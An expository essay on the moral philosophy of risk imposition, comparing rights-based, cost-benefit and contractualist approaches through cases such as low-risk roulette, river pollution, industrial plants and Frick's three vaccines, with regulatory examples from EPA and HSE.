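| Act | Risk of death to one person | Expected loss of life |
|---|---|---|
| Making toast | 1 in a billion | 1.3 seconds |
| Pouring the chemical into the river | 1 in a million | 21 minutes |
| Roulette with 100,000 revolvers | 1 in 600,000 | 35 minutes |
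| Dumping the chemical in the pond | 1 in 1,000 | 15 days |
| Roulette with one revolver | 1 in 6 | 6.7 years |

On this scale, a slice of toast plausibly outweighs the neighbour's loss of a second or so. McCarthy adds that speeding usually does too little good to justify its risks, but may be permissible when the driver is taking a critically injured passenger to hospital. The right no longer leads to paralysis, because the smaller the risk an act imposes, the less good it must do to be permissible.

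The river case is harder for McCarthy than it first appears. Polluting the river is far worse if we add the burdens together, since the people downstream lose forty years between them, compared with fifteen days for the neighbour. McCarthy wants to add them. He suggests that the rights of the million "somehow aggregate" into a stronger constraint, though he admits that nobody has a clear theory of how. If the polluter had to justify himself to one person at a time, the river would be easier to defend, since he could point out to each person downstream that the neighbour by the pond would have lost a thousand times as much. On McCarthy's view, everyone at risk has a claim to a justification, even the toast-maker's neighbour, but each person's having a right doesn't settle whether that justification may appeal to totals.

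Hecht objects to multiplying harm by probability for a different reason. She argues in the Stockholm University project that rights protect people's interests, and that some people care more than others about avoiding a gamble. She therefore proposes that the strength of a person's right should depend on their own attitude to risk. This takes the individual seriously, but it gives a cautious pedestrian a stronger right against a passing driver than a reckless pedestrian has, and the driver usually can't tell the two apart. Hecht lists impracticality and unfairness to risk-seekers among the objections she has to answer.

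### Whether trivial infringements cheapen rights

On McCarthy's view, we constantly infringe one another's rights. Thomson took this as a good reason to reject the Risk Thesis, since imposing a one in ten million risk on someone by driving past them hardly seems to affect their rights at all. Other philosophers worry that if wanting toast is enough to override a right, rights no longer matter much.

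McCarthy suspects that our resistance to the idea of trivial infringements is left over from the mistaken belief that rights are absolute. He also thinks we take risks too lightly, especially small risks to large numbers of people, and that accepting the Risk Thesis might correct this. He answers the fear that people will lose respect for rights by pointing out that a philosophical theory of rights needn't change how we talk about them in public.

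These replies deal better with the effects of the theory than with its content. Smith's objection requires only that some reasons, such as one's own pleasure, are of the wrong kind to justify infringing a right, not that rights are absolute. Many philosophers accept something like this when they describe rights as "trumps", and it fits the roulette case, where the player's enjoyment seems to count for nothing. A defender of the Risk Thesis who says a taste for toast can justify an infringement can't also say that pleasure never justifies one. If the player has a billion revolvers, the sleeper's expected loss is about a fifth of a second, so a player who enjoys the game enough may go ahead unless something besides the burden and the benefit matters.

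### Why intentions do not separate roulette from toast

McCarthy saw this difficulty. In his example, a man goes for a drive in the country every Sunday purely for pleasure, exposing Jones, who lives by the road, to a one-in-a-million risk of death. That seems permissible, but it seems wrong for him to get the same pleasure by firing a revolver with a million chambers at Jones, even though the risks are equal. (A real drive is probably safer than this. At the American average, a forty-mile outing has about a one in 10.6 million chance of killing any pedestrian.)

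McCarthy's explanation is that the man with the revolver *intends* to put Jones at risk, whereas the driver merely foresees that he will. If intended infringements are harder to justify than foreseen ones, someone who accepts the Risk Thesis can condemn the game and permit the drive. McCarthy also uses this distinction against the threshold version. It seems to matter mainly for bad outcomes that we have rights against, so a theorist who denies that a one-in-a-million risk infringes any right can't easily use it.

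Smith changes the intentions while keeping the acts the same. Suppose a man's toaster is broken, and someone offers to make him toast if he plays low-risk roulette on his neighbour. He only wants breakfast and has no wish to endanger anyone, but playing is hardly any better than if he had wanted to create the risk. Now suppose another man dislikes toast and switches on his toaster only because it puts his neighbour at a minute risk. His motive is nasty, but the neighbour wouldn't be justified in breaking his fingers to stop him, and it would be vindictive to punish him.

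McCarthy could reply that the man with the broken toaster does intend the risk, because he uses it as a means to get toast. Smith doubts this, because the man's means is playing the game, just as an ordinary toast-maker's means is using the toaster. Each foresees the risk but isn't motivated by it. Holm's version, which depends on whether the risk is among the agent's *reasons* for acting, has the same trouble distinguishing the two cases. Intentions may affect how harshly we judge the person, but they don't explain why playing the game is outrageous and using a toaster is not.

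Nozick suggested that mining, trains and cars differ from roulette because they have value for society or are a normal part of people's lives. Smith replies that making toast would be no worse if hardly anyone owned a toaster, and that low-risk roulette would not become acceptable if a town had played it for generations and cared about the tradition.

### Harm that would need a special explanation

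Smith's own solution changes what we mean by risk. If we heard that a man died when someone played roulette on him with one of 100,000 revolvers, we would find his death unlikely but not puzzling. The bullet had to be in some chamber, and that chamber was as normal a place for it as any other. But if we heard that a neighbour had died because someone made toast, we would want to know how that could have happened. Perhaps the wiring was faulty, something flammable was next to the toaster, and the man making the toast had gone out.

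On what Smith calls the "normic" account, the risk of a harm depends on how abnormal it would be for the act to lead to it, and a harm is abnormal to the extent that it needs special explanation. He ranks possible ways the world could be, with the most normal at rank 0. The abnormality of a harm, given an act, is the rank of the most normal worlds in which the act causes the harm minus the rank of the most normal worlds in which the agent performs the act. For roulette the result is 0 however many revolvers there are, because the sleeper dies in some of the most normal worlds in which the man plays. If the most normal worlds in which making toast kills the neighbour have rank 7, and making toast is itself perfectly normal (rank 0), the result is 7.

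Smith defends a right that others not act in ways that would make harm to us too normal an outcome. Low-risk roulette infringes this right but making toast doesn't, and no probability threshold could separate the two cases in this way. Smith allows that probability can matter too. Doubling the number of revolvers halves one kind of risk, and he thinks this is why playing with 100,000 revolvers may be less bad than playing with one.

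His account also changes the river case. When risk is measured by probability, it can be likely that somebody will be harmed even though each person is very unlikely to be. This can't happen with normic risk. If there is a normal world in which someone downstream falls ill, that particular person is at high normic risk. Suppose the amount of chemical reaching each person varies with the current and with how they use the water, and the highest amounts are harmful. Then nobody's illness would need special explanation, so pouring the chemical into the river infringes a million rights, while using the pond infringes one.

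But suppose a high fence keeps people away from the river and trespassers face prosecution. A person could then get sick only by climbing the fence, and that would call for an explanation. Smith accepts that using the river might then infringe nobody's rights and be preferable to using the pond, even if the chemical is so potent that the chance of someone getting sick is still above 60%. He says that anyone who thinks the river is always worse must find a reason other than individual rights. He may be right, but a defender of the probability threshold could say the same about the original river case. Smith's advantage over the threshold is therefore clearer in the roulette case than in this one.

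Smith tentatively suggests why normalcy should matter. If the toaster starts a fatal fire, the death is partly due to faulty wiring or some other circumstance outside the man's control, so he isn't fully responsible for it. By contrast, a man who kills someone by playing low-risk roulette is fully responsible, even if the shot was very unlikely to kill.

The account has more trouble with industry. In a plant with good safety systems, a deadly leak might require a cracked valve, a failed alarm and a missed inspection. Each of these would need explaining, so the neighbours are at low normic risk even if such leaks are fairly common. Smith suggests that we might have two rights, one against high probabilities of harm and one against harm that would be a normal outcome. The first would protect the neighbours if the chance of a leak were one in fifty, but neither would protect a million people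 who each face a one-in-a-million chance of death from equipment failure. On Smith's view, although the man with the revolver owes the sleeper a justification, the plant's owner may have infringed none of these people's rights.

Car exhaust raises the opposite problem. Like the chemical in the unfenced river, fumes reach different people in different amounts, and it isn't clear that we would need a special explanation if they made a passer-by ill. If no such explanation is needed, every driver infringes the rights of everyone on the pavement, and the problem of paralysis returns. Whether an outcome needs a special explanation also depends on how we describe the act. A fatal fire is a strange result of using a toaster, but less strange if we describe the act as using a toaster with a frayed cord. Smith acknowledges that a complete theory would need a principled way to choose the description.

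### Risks that the agent can control

Steigleder responds to the problem of paralysis by arguing that a ban on all risky acts would itself infringe rights, because people are entitled to a reasonable amount of freedom. He therefore holds that each person has a right that others not expose them to serious risks without sufficient reasons, and also a right, within limits, to do things that put others at risk. When these rights conflict, protecting those at risk has priority, because they are in the agent's power while the agent is not in theirs.

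He sorts risks into two kinds. People may generally impose what he calls F-risks (for freedom), because prohibiting them would restrict agents too much. These include risks of minor harm, such as passing on a cold, and risks of death that the agent can control by taking care. All other risks are W-risks (for well-being), which are wrong to impose without a special justification, such as the consent of the people affected. Driving attentively within the rules creates an F-risk, while driving carelessly creates a W-risk. A gas stove is acceptable if its owner uses it properly and checks the supply line when it gets old.

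This account easily allows making toast and rules out polluting the river, since the polluter has no control over where the chemical goes and only wants to save money. Its verdict on low-risk roulette depends on what "control" means. Steigleder says that agents control a risk if they can be sufficiently certain that it won't lead to harm. A player with a billion revolvers can be more certain of that than most drivers, so if certainty is enough, he controls the risk. If control means preventing harm through one's own precautions, he doesn't, because he relies on luck when he could have looked in the chamber. This second reading fits Steigleder's examples better and explains why roulette differs from driving. However, careful drivers still kill people when a tyre bursts or a child runs out, and Steigleder admits that calling their risk controllable is controversial.

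A right against risks imposed "without sufficient reasons" doesn't specify which reasons are sufficient, so it may be open to McCarthy's complaint about a right not to have one's drugs taken "impermissibly". Steigleder anticipates this objection and replies that his two principles belong to a more general theory of people's basic and equal rights, which can fill such gaps. His version also comes closer than the others to the view that risk-takers owe each person a justification, because the right itself requires them to have good enough reasons. For everyday risks, though, the reasons are general. If a pedestrian asks why people may drive at all, Steigleder's answer is that a ban would take too much freedom from everyone who drives with care, and a careful driver owes the pedestrian no further justification of her own.

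## Total benefit and justification to each person

Steigleder's right doesn't specify which reasons are enough to justify a serious risk. The safety official would consider only total benefits and harms, while her opponents would ask whether we could justify the activity to each person it affects, including whoever stands to lose most. The two standards often lead to the same conclusion, since both rule out an activity that is dangerous and useless. They lead to different conclusions when many people gain a little and a few lose, or risk losing, a great deal.

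### The price of a small risk

Utilitarianism is the best-known theory based on totals. In its simplest version, the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall, whoever enjoys it. Governments use a related method, cost-benefit analysis, which measures each gain by what people would pay for it and adds up these amounts instead of well-being. Analysts therefore need to know what people would pay to avoid a risk of death in order to compare that risk with cheaper electricity or a shorter journey.

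The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) explains the usual method in *Mortality Risk Valuation*. Suppose that 100,000 people would pay an average of $100 each to lower their chance of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000. That reduction would prevent one death among them on average, and together they would pay $10 million. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life. EPA stresses that it isn't what anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death.

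If a statistical life is worth $10 million, a one-in-a-million chance of death counts as a loss of $10. When *n* people each face a chance *p* of death, the risk costs *n* × *p* × $10 million, and an activity passes the test if its benefits exceed its other costs by more than that amount. A chemical plant that exposes a million people to a one-in-a-million risk each year passes if its benefits exceed its other costs by more than $10 million a year.

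We can apply the same arithmetic to the man with the toxic chemical. Using the pond puts one neighbour at a 1 in 1,000 risk, valued at $10,000, while using the river creates risks valued at $10 million. If safe disposal would cost him $50,000, using the river fails the test by a wide margin, but using the pond passes because he saves five times the value assigned to his neighbour's risk. Analysts wouldn't apply the underlying figure of $10 million per death to the sleeper's one-in-six risk, which simple multiplication would price at about $1.7 million. The figure comes from what people pay to avoid small risks, and most people would want far more than $1.7 million to let someone play Russian roulette on them.

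As EPA explains, a policy can pass the test without benefiting everyone, as long as the people who gain could in principle compensate the people who lose and still come out ahead. The man could pay his neighbour $10,000 and keep $40,000, but he passes the test whether or not he pays. EPA acknowledges that the test does not account for who gains and who loses, and says that officials usually need other information.

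### Official values and a change of practice

American agencies use values of roughly this size. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), in a version that took effect in March 2026, sets the value at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. The value for 2012 was $9.1 million, and it has risen with prices and real incomes. At the current value, a one-in-a-million risk is valued at $14.20. EPA's default is $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, which its analysts update to the year of the analysis.

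In January 2026, EPA announced that it would no longer put a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing two major air pollutants, fine particles and ozone (EPA 2026). The announcement came in its economic analysis of a rule on gas turbines. EPA argued that its earlier estimates had given the public a false sense of precision, because it is uncertain how low concentrations affect health and how to value the deaths avoided. It will still estimate emissions in tons, but it will not value the health effects until it is confident enough in its models. In the same analysis, EPA estimated that the rule would save turbine operators between $34 million and $87 million over the years to 2032, at a 3% discount rate.

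W. Kip Viscusi, who helped develop the government's methods for valuing health risks, criticized the change, calling a zero value for expected lives saved "unprecedented" (Carrier Management, 2026). In KIOS's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026), EPA's press secretary says the agency still considers health effects and has only stopped putting a dollar amount on them. In the same report, the environmental lawyer Richard Revesz objects that officials will find the benefits easier to ignore if only the costs are in dollars.

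Revesz's objection is serious for anyone who weighs totals, because leaving a loss out of a sum has the same effect as entering it as zero. Doubt about the size of a loss is a reason to give a range. EPA had earlier estimated that reductions in fine particles were preventing more than 230,000 deaths a year, which would be worth $2.3 trillion at $10 million each. Even if that estimate were ten times too high, the benefit would still be about $230 billion a year.

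Cost-benefit totals don't always determine what EPA does. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) points out that the Clean Air Act requires EPA to set standards without weighing industry's costs against the monetary value of better health. Presidents introduced the cost-benefit requirement separately, by executive order.

### Limits on the risk to one person

Some regulators also limit the risk that any one person may face. The British Health and Safety Executive's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers decisions about major industrial hazards, divides risks into three regions. Risks in the top region are unacceptable and those in the bottom region are broadly acceptable. A risk in between is tolerable only if whoever creates it has made it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

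For members of the public, the boundaries are the yearly risks HSE used in 2001, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. The upper limit for workers is higher, at 1 in 1,000. According to the safety consultancy Risktec, hazardous industries around the world generally accept these figures. HSE first developed the approach for nuclear power, and ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, cautions in a document on the nuclear limits that the same numbers needn't apply to every industry. In 2025 HSE said it was republishing the framework online and did not intend to change its principles.

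Here are three imaginary plants that a pure total cannot tell apart.

| Plant | Neighbours exposed | Yearly risk to each | Expected deaths a year | Cost at $10 million per death | HSE region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 in 500 | 0.02 | $200,000 | Unacceptable |
| B | 1,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 0.02 | $200,000 | Tolerable if ALARP |
| C | 20,000 | 1 in a million | 0.02 | $200,000 | Broadly acceptable |

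Suppose each plant could eliminate its risk for $1 million a year. If only totals matter, none should, because each would spend $1 million to avoid a loss of $200,000. Under HSE's limits, plant A has to reduce the risk however much its customers benefit, because each of its ten neighbours faces twenty times the highest tolerable risk.

Plant B's owner can still appeal to cost, but the legal test gives safety more weight than cost. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal held that a precaution is reasonably practicable unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. The owner would have to argue that spending five times what the reduction in risk is worth is grossly disproportionate.

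The upper limit therefore gives each of plant A's neighbours an objection that no benefit to other people can override. Plant B's neighbours have weaker protection. They can insist on more safety than the totals would justify, but not on safety regardless of cost.

### The case for totals

Someone who judges by total benefit could reply that these limits lead to more deaths. Plant A would be spending $1 million a year to prevent 0.02 expected deaths, or $50 million per death. If road barriers prevent one death for every $10 million spent, the same money would prevent 0.1 expected deaths, five times as many. The people the barriers would save have as much to lose as plant A's neighbours. A company that avoids an expense will probably not spend the money on road barriers, but a government does face this choice when it allocates its own safety budget.

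The total benefit also doesn't depend on whether anyone can name the people who will die. Suppose a rescue service can use its budget either to reach one trapped miner or to buy equipment that will prevent five deaths in other mines. We know who the trapped miner is, while the other five could be anyone who works underground. But they too will be particular people with families, and it's hard to see why not knowing who they are should make their deaths matter less. Other things being equal, a utilitarian would buy the equipment because it prevents five deaths rather than one.

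Cost-benefit analysis follows these principles less closely than utilitarianism does. What people will pay depends on how much money they have, so if analysts used each person's own figure, endangering poor people would be cheaper than endangering rich ones. EPA avoids this by using the same value for everyone, regardless of age or income. A method based strictly on what people will pay could also favour identifiable victims. The trapped miner would give everything he owns to be rescued, while each of the thousands of miners who might need the equipment would pay only a little for it.

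Fried, in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, argues that we can't regulate ordinary risky conduct without weighing some people's gains against other people's losses. If people are free to drive, build and manufacture things, they can be expected to hurt somebody, and protecting everyone from that harm would take away the freedom. She thinks principles forbidding such trade-offs are workable only in a few unusual cases, because they would prohibit everything if applied to everyday conduct.

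Fried also notes that totals and individual interests roughly coincide when risks and benefits fall evenly. Suppose a plant gives each of a million residents a benefit worth $30 a year, along with a one-in-a-million risk that counts as a loss of $10. Each resident comes out $20 ahead and so has reason to want the plant. If only half the residents get a benefit, worth $60 each, the total is the same, but the other 500,000 are each $10 worse off than they would be without the plant.

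Fried regards uneven cases like this as exceptions when the risk is of bodily harm, but outsiders often bear such risks without sharing the benefits. Morgan-Knapp (2015), in *Nonconsequentialist Precaution*, proposes that regulators permit a socially beneficial risky activity only if nobody can be expected to end up worse off because of it. The plant could meet that condition by becoming safer or by sharing its benefits with the other half of the town.

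### The separateness of persons

A person might reasonably choose a painful operation now to avoid worse pain later, because she herself will benefit. John Rawls, Thomas Nagel and Robert Nozick all objected that utilitarians extend this reasoning from one life to a whole society. As Steuwer (2021) puts it in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, a utilitarian seems to treat everyone's benefits and burdens as though they belonged to a single entity. But when one person suffers so that others can gain, nobody experiences both the suffering and the gain. Philosophers call this the objection from the separateness of persons.

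Scanlon's Transmitter Room case illustrates the objection. Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station and is suffering extremely painful electric shocks. The only way to rescue him is to interrupt the signal for about fifteen minutes, which will upset millions of people watching a World Cup match. Almost everyone agrees that we should rescue him.

This result is hard to reach by adding up harms. Suppose the shocks are a million times as bad for Jones as the interruption is for each viewer. If more than a million people are watching, leaving him where he is does less total harm than interrupting the broadcast. We could say that his pain is a hundred million times as bad, but the same would be true with a larger audience. As long as each viewer loses something and Jones's pain is only finitely bad, the combined loss of some number of viewers will outweigh his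 pain.

A utilitarian might answer that the viewers would be horrified to learn that Jones was suffering so they could watch the match, so rescuing him would produce the greater total benefit after all. But this makes his rescue depend on the viewers' sympathy. If they were callous, or never found out about him, he would have to wait. Steuwer draws the more natural conclusion that we shouldn't add up trivial complaints to outweigh one person's serious complaint.

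The case casts doubt on the official's assumption that enough small benefits can justify any burden, however large. It doesn't show that numbers never matter. If interrupting the signal would cause a hundred other workers the same shocks, most people would hesitate to rescue Jones. The case also doesn't involve risk, since everyone knows who will suffer and how much.

### Scanlon's test

Scanlon's contractualism builds the separateness of persons into a test of right and wrong. An act is wrong if it would be ruled out by any set of general principles that no one could reasonably reject. Because the principles are general, we have to consider what it would be like if everyone were permitted to act in a certain way, as well as what would happen on a particular occasion.

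*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer 2025) sets out two constraints on reasonable rejection. The individualist restriction lets people reject a principle only for personal reasons, which concern the well-being, claims or status of an individual in a particular position. The World Cup viewers therefore can't combine their complaints, since none of them suffers the combined loss. Under the greater burden principle, it is unreasonable to reject a principle because it burdens you if every alternative would burden someone else much more.

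Personal reasons needn't be about harm. Endörfer cites Rahul Kumar's distinction between instrumental reasons, which concern the benefits and burdens that a permission would bring someone, and intrinsic reasons, which concern the significance of permitting the conduct at all. The sleeper could give both kinds of reason for rejecting a principle that permits roulette. The game might kill him, and even if it didn't, the principle would entitle other people to gamble with his life.

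If we consider only burdens, the two constraints suggest a simple procedure. For each possible principle, we find the person with the strongest objection to it. We then compare these objections one to one and adopt the principle whose strongest objection is weakest.

In one of Endörfer's examples, we could kill Bob to spare ten million people slight discomfort, and we know for certain what will happen either way. Bob can object to a principle that permits the killing because he will lose his life, while the strongest objection to a principle that forbids it comes from someone who will be slightly uncomfortable. Bob's objection is far stronger, so killing him is wrong, and it would still be wrong if it spared ten billion people the discomfort. A utilitarian would have to approve of killing Bob to spare the ten million if sparing each person did more than a ten-millionth as much good as his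 death did harm.

The procedure is harder to apply when people face equal burdens. Fried mentions John Taurek's dilemma, in which a rescuer can save either five people on one rock or one person on another. Each of the six will die if not rescued, so nobody's objection is stronger than anyone else's. The safety official has no such difficulty and saves the five.

Scanlon tries to reach the same answer without aggregating. He imagines that each rock first holds one person and the rescuer regards the choice as a tie. If four more people appear on one rock and the rescuer still regards it as a tie, each of the four can complain that the rescuer gave no weight to saving their life. Each makes this complaint on their own behalf, so it satisfies the individualist restriction. Fried suspects that many contractualist principles are really forms of aggregation, and this argument is open to that objection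 because the additional people do determine which group is saved. But it doesn't let trivial complaints outweigh serious ones, so Jones and Bob would still be safe.

### Complaints belong to standpoints

Under Scanlon's test, a chemical plant can be justifiable to each of a million people without its manager having to write to them all and win over anyone who disagrees. The complaints that matter belong to what contractualists call standpoints, which are positions that people can occupy, such as living downwind of the plant or needing its products. A standpoint comes with the reasons that people in that position normally have, including reasons to care about their physical safety and their freedom to pursue relationships.

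Fried thinks that Scanlon uses general reasons of this kind to avoid having to find out what every affected person actually prefers, and to exclude eccentric or objectionable preferences. A man who would burn down the plant because he hates its colour can't reject a principle for that reason. But a baby downwind has the same complaint about poisonous gas as her parents, although she can't express it.

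Standpoints also make justification possible when the people involved know nothing about each other. A driver doesn't need to know how a particular pedestrian feels about risk, as she would under Hecht's proposal. And the shooter can't escape criticism by pointing out that the sleeper never complained. Both cases depend on whether someone in the pedestrian's or sleeper's position could reasonably reject a principle permitting the conduct.

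The imaginary representatives stand for individuals and never for groups, so "each person" has not dropped out of the theory, as the safety official may suspect. An adequate justification has to answer the complaint of whoever is worst placed, which a justification by totals need not do. The official has a better objection about how finely to describe the standpoints. If "living near the plant" is one standpoint, a resident with severe asthma may have a complaint that the general description leaves out. But if her asthma defines a separate standpoint, we need to explain why other facts about people, such as their unusual fears, don't.

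### When nobody knows the burdens

Bob's case was easy to judge because everyone knew that he would die. Suppose that instead of killing him, we could spare the ten million people their discomfort by releasing a gas that drifts over ten million others. The gas gives each of those others a one-in-ten-million chance of death and no benefit. There is still one expected death, although it is possible that nobody will die. A utilitarian who goes by expected totals ranks the two choices equally.

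The new case is much harder for a contractualist. Under the greater burden principle, we compare the discomfort with the burden on an outsider, but we don't know what that burden is. If it is a one-in-ten-million chance of death, it may be less serious than the discomfort, but if it is death, it is as serious as Bob's.

Almost all the risks that drivers, airlines and factories create are more like the gas than the killing of Bob. Fried observes that people rarely, if ever, know how a principle will affect them before they have to accept or reject it. Endörfer says that contractualism would have little practical relevance if it applied only when we knew the consequences. Some contractualists respond by discounting each outsider's complaint according to how unlikely the harm is. Others count in full the complaint of whoever can be expected to die, even though nobody can yet say who that is.

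## Judging a risk by each person's prospects beforehand

Ex ante contractualism keeps Scanlon's one-to-one comparison but measures each complaint before anyone knows the outcome. In the gas case, each outsider can complain only of a one-in-ten-million chance of death, which shortens the expected life of someone with forty years left by about two minutes. If each of the ten million people on the other side would otherwise be uncomfortable all day, each has a stronger complaint than any outsider, and we may release the gas. We still may not kill Bob, who would be certain to die, even though releasing the gas would also kill one person on average.

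### Comparing complaints step by step

A choice between two principles takes four steps.

1. List everyone who would gain or lose under either principle.
2. For each person, multiply every possible gain or loss by its probability for that person, given the evidence available at the time, and add up the results. The sum describes the person's prospects under that principle.
3. For each principle, find the person whose prospects it lowers most compared with the alternative. That person has the strongest complaint against it.
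4. Choose the principle that faces the weaker of these two complaints.

If Eᵢ(A) and Eᵢ(B) are person *i*'s expected well-being under principle A and an alternative principle B, then *i*'s complaint against A is Eᵢ(B) − Eᵢ(A). The strongest complaint against A is the largest of these differences. Each difference adds up possible gains and losses only within one person's life.

Endörfer applies the method to a case from the philosopher Elizabeth Ashford, in which parts occasionally fall off aircraft and severely injure people on the ground. Ten million people live under flight paths and never fly. Each has a one-in-a-million chance of such an injury over a lifetime, so we can expect about ten of them to be hurt.

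If the injury is the loss of an arm, and that is as bad as losing ten years of life, then a one-in-a-million chance of it is as bad for each outsider as losing about five minutes. If the debris always killed, the loss would be about 21 minutes. If we banned flying, some passengers would never again see relatives overseas, and each of them would lose far more than five minutes' worth of life. The strongest complaint against the ban is therefore much greater than the strongest complaint against flying, so flying is permissible under this method. Endörfer adds that most of us accept burdens as small as the outsiders' every day, for example when we eat opposite someone who is clumsy with a knife.

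This comparison leaves out the ten expected injuries because no single person faces all ten. The answer would be the same if a hundred million people lived under the flight paths.

### Frick's three vaccines

Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, imagines a virus that will kill one million children unless we produce one of three vaccines.

- Vaccine 1 saves every child but leaves each of them with one permanently paralysed leg.
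- Vaccine 2 gives every child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying because the vaccine has no effect. The risks to different children are independent.
- Vaccine 3 fully protects 999,000 children but does nothing for the other 1,000, whose genes make it useless. We know who they are.

In *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, Rüger (2018) compares the vaccines by assuming that a life in full health is worth 10, a life with a paralysed leg 8 and an early death 0. Each child's prospects are then worth 8 with Vaccine 1 and 9.99 with Vaccine 2. With Vaccine 3, they are worth 10 for most children and 0 for the thousand who would die.

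| Choice | Strongest complaint against the first | Strongest complaint against the second | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine 1 or 2 | 1.99 (every child) | None | Vaccine 2 |
| Vaccine 1 or 3 | 2 (each of the 999,000) | 8 (each of the 1,000) | Vaccine 1 |
| Vaccine 2 or 3 | 0.01 (each of the 999,000) | 9.99 (each of the 1,000) | Vaccine 2 |

The safety official would see no difference between Vaccines 2 and 3, since we can expect a thousand deaths with either, and would prefer both to Vaccine 1. Frick ranks Vaccine 3 last because, in his words, "there is someone whom we know will die," whereas with Vaccine 2 we know only that someone will die.

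Frick defends Vaccine 2 by breaking the policy down into a million separate gambles. Suppose Ann were the only child with the virus. A parent who cared only about Ann's interests would choose Vaccine 2, because 9.99 is more than 8. The same reasoning applies to every other child. If Ann dies, we can tell her parents that we did what was best for her on the evidence we had. If we had chosen Vaccine 1, we couldn't say that to any child's parents. Frick concludes that when one option gives everybody better prospects than any other, we should choose it. Economists call this the ex ante Pareto principle.

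The probabilities in this argument are relative to our evidence, so it matters what evidence we could have gathered. Rüger reports a variant in which a very expensive test would identify the children whom a vaccine cannot help. Frick thinks we may vaccinate without testing, because there are justifiable limits on what we must spend to learn about each child. This defence would fail if the test were cheap. If it did not, a chemical company could weaken its neighbours' complaints against its plant by deliberately not finding out which of them have asthma. Steuwer proposes discounting complaints by objective risk instead, so that ignorance alone would never weaken them.

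### Outsiders who have nothing to gain

Breaking a policy into separate gambles works for people who might benefit from it. Endörfer also discusses outsiders who would not benefit, such as Jeb, an Amish farmer whose field lies under a busy flight path. Someone who cared only about Jeb would vote against air travel, because it exposes him to a small chance of a terrible injury and gives him nothing in return. Frick calls such cases "competitive at the ex ante stage", meaning that the interests of the people who might benefit conflict with those of the outsiders even before anyone is hurt. Endörfer points out that these cases cannot be split into gambles with the same odds for everyone.

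So we can't tell Jeb what we told Ann's parents, only that a ban would have been worse for some passenger than the risk was for him. This is still a justification to Jeb, because it compares his loss with one other person's and ignores how many passengers there are. But it requires him to accept a risk for a stranger's sake, which Ann didn't have to do when she was vaccinated.

In a competitive case of Frick's that Rüger describes, a miner called Jones is trapped and will die unless the company pays for a rescue. The same money would cut the risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1% for each of 100 other miners, saving two lives on average. If only one other miner stood to benefit, we would obviously rescue Jones, because certain death is a far greater loss than two extra percentage points of risk. Frick argues that adding 99 more miners doesn't change this, since none of them has a stronger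 claim than the first. He concedes that we should let Jones die if enough other miners would benefit, and that contractualism then has to be combined with a principle about overall well-being.

Some contractualists would treat such choices differently from Frick. In the abstract of a talk at the Australian National University, Kumar argues that contractualists choosing between curing some people and vaccinating others should favour vaccinating whenever it changes how many people we can expect to live.

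Jones's complaint prevails because the danger is concentrated on him. Anyone who faces only a tiny risk, as Jeb does, has a weak complaint, and one passenger with a moderately good reason to fly is enough to outweigh it.

### Flying with due care

Kumar thinks Jeb can demand more than this comparison suggests. In a passage Endörfer quotes, Kumar says that people have good reasons to want the opportunities commercial aviation gives them, and that the risk is an important reason for objecting to it. In his view, a principle permitting flights can answer that objection if it requires airlines to take due care and gives anyone they injure a claim to compensation.

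The duty of care matters because a ban isn't the only alternative to the way airlines now fly. Jeb might have a very good objection to flying without inspections even if he has no good objection to flying in general. The same four steps can help determine which precautions he can insist on. Suppose that without regular checks for loose panels, each outsider's lifetime risk of losing an arm would be three in a million instead of one in a million. If a death counts as a loss of $10 million and a lost arm as a quarter of that, the extra risk is equivalent to a $5 loss for each outsider. The checks would then be compulsory if they cost each passenger $2 over a lifetime, but not if they cost $8.

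On Kumar's account of wronging, an airline that skips a compulsory check wrongs everyone it endangers, as does the plant manager who skips an inspection. In *Risking Future Generations*, Kumar (2018) makes a similar claim about a policy that gives us slightly better lives but risks leaving thousands of people in the further future with an incurable disease. He thinks adopting it wrongs the people it puts at risk, and that we can conclude this without knowing how things turn out.

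Ex ante contractualists don't have to agree with him about this. James (2012) notes in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* that they can say the agent wrongs only the people who end up injured. Each of those people could complain that the agent was in a position to know that somebody in their situation would probably get hurt. On that version, everyone's prospects beforehand determine whether the airline acted permissibly, but nobody has a grievance if nothing falls off the aircraft. So the method doesn't settle whether a pure risk wrongs anyone.

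James also emphasises that what people must take into account depends on what they can know. The chance of killing someone on a drive to the shop may be so small that a driver who follows the rules of the road need not consider it. An authority that regulates thousands of such trips can see the larger pattern and may have to change the rules in response. A driver can therefore justify her trip to a pedestrian even when the government can't justify its speed limit to him.

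### Advantages of looking ahead

People who impose risks have to decide before they know the outcome, and ex ante contractualism judges them by information they could have used. It also permits much of ordinary life, including flying, that we would have to give up if outsiders could reject any activity that would eventually injure one of them. Rüger reports that Scanlon originally assessed principles by their outcomes but changed his mind, crediting an early version of Frick's paper.

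The method also distinguishes between the three plants, which have the same cost-benefit totals. If 100,000 customers share the $1 million a year that it costs to remove a plant's risk, each pays $10. At $10 million per death, the yearly risk to each neighbour is valued at $20,000 for plant A, $200 for plant B and $10 for plant C. Plants A and B must remove their risks, while for plant C the two amounts are equal. This is close to how British regulators sort such risks, and it gives a reason for looking at the risk to each individual.

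In *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, John (2014) finds a similar advantage in public health. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose drew attention to a conflict between helping the people at greatest risk and saving the greatest number. John argues that ex ante contractualism fits our intuitions about many of these cases, but might be impossible to square with all our moral intuitions. John concludes that even if it can't supply a whole ethics of risk, it picks out considerations that matter for any such theory.

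Contractualists still disagree about the ex ante view. Endörfer counts James, Frick and Kumar among its defenders, and Rüger and Jussi Suikkanen among those who look to expected outcomes instead. Rüger, who surveyed the debate in *Philosophy Compass* in 2025, objects that Frick's method lets many minor harms outweigh a death whenever nobody knows who will die.

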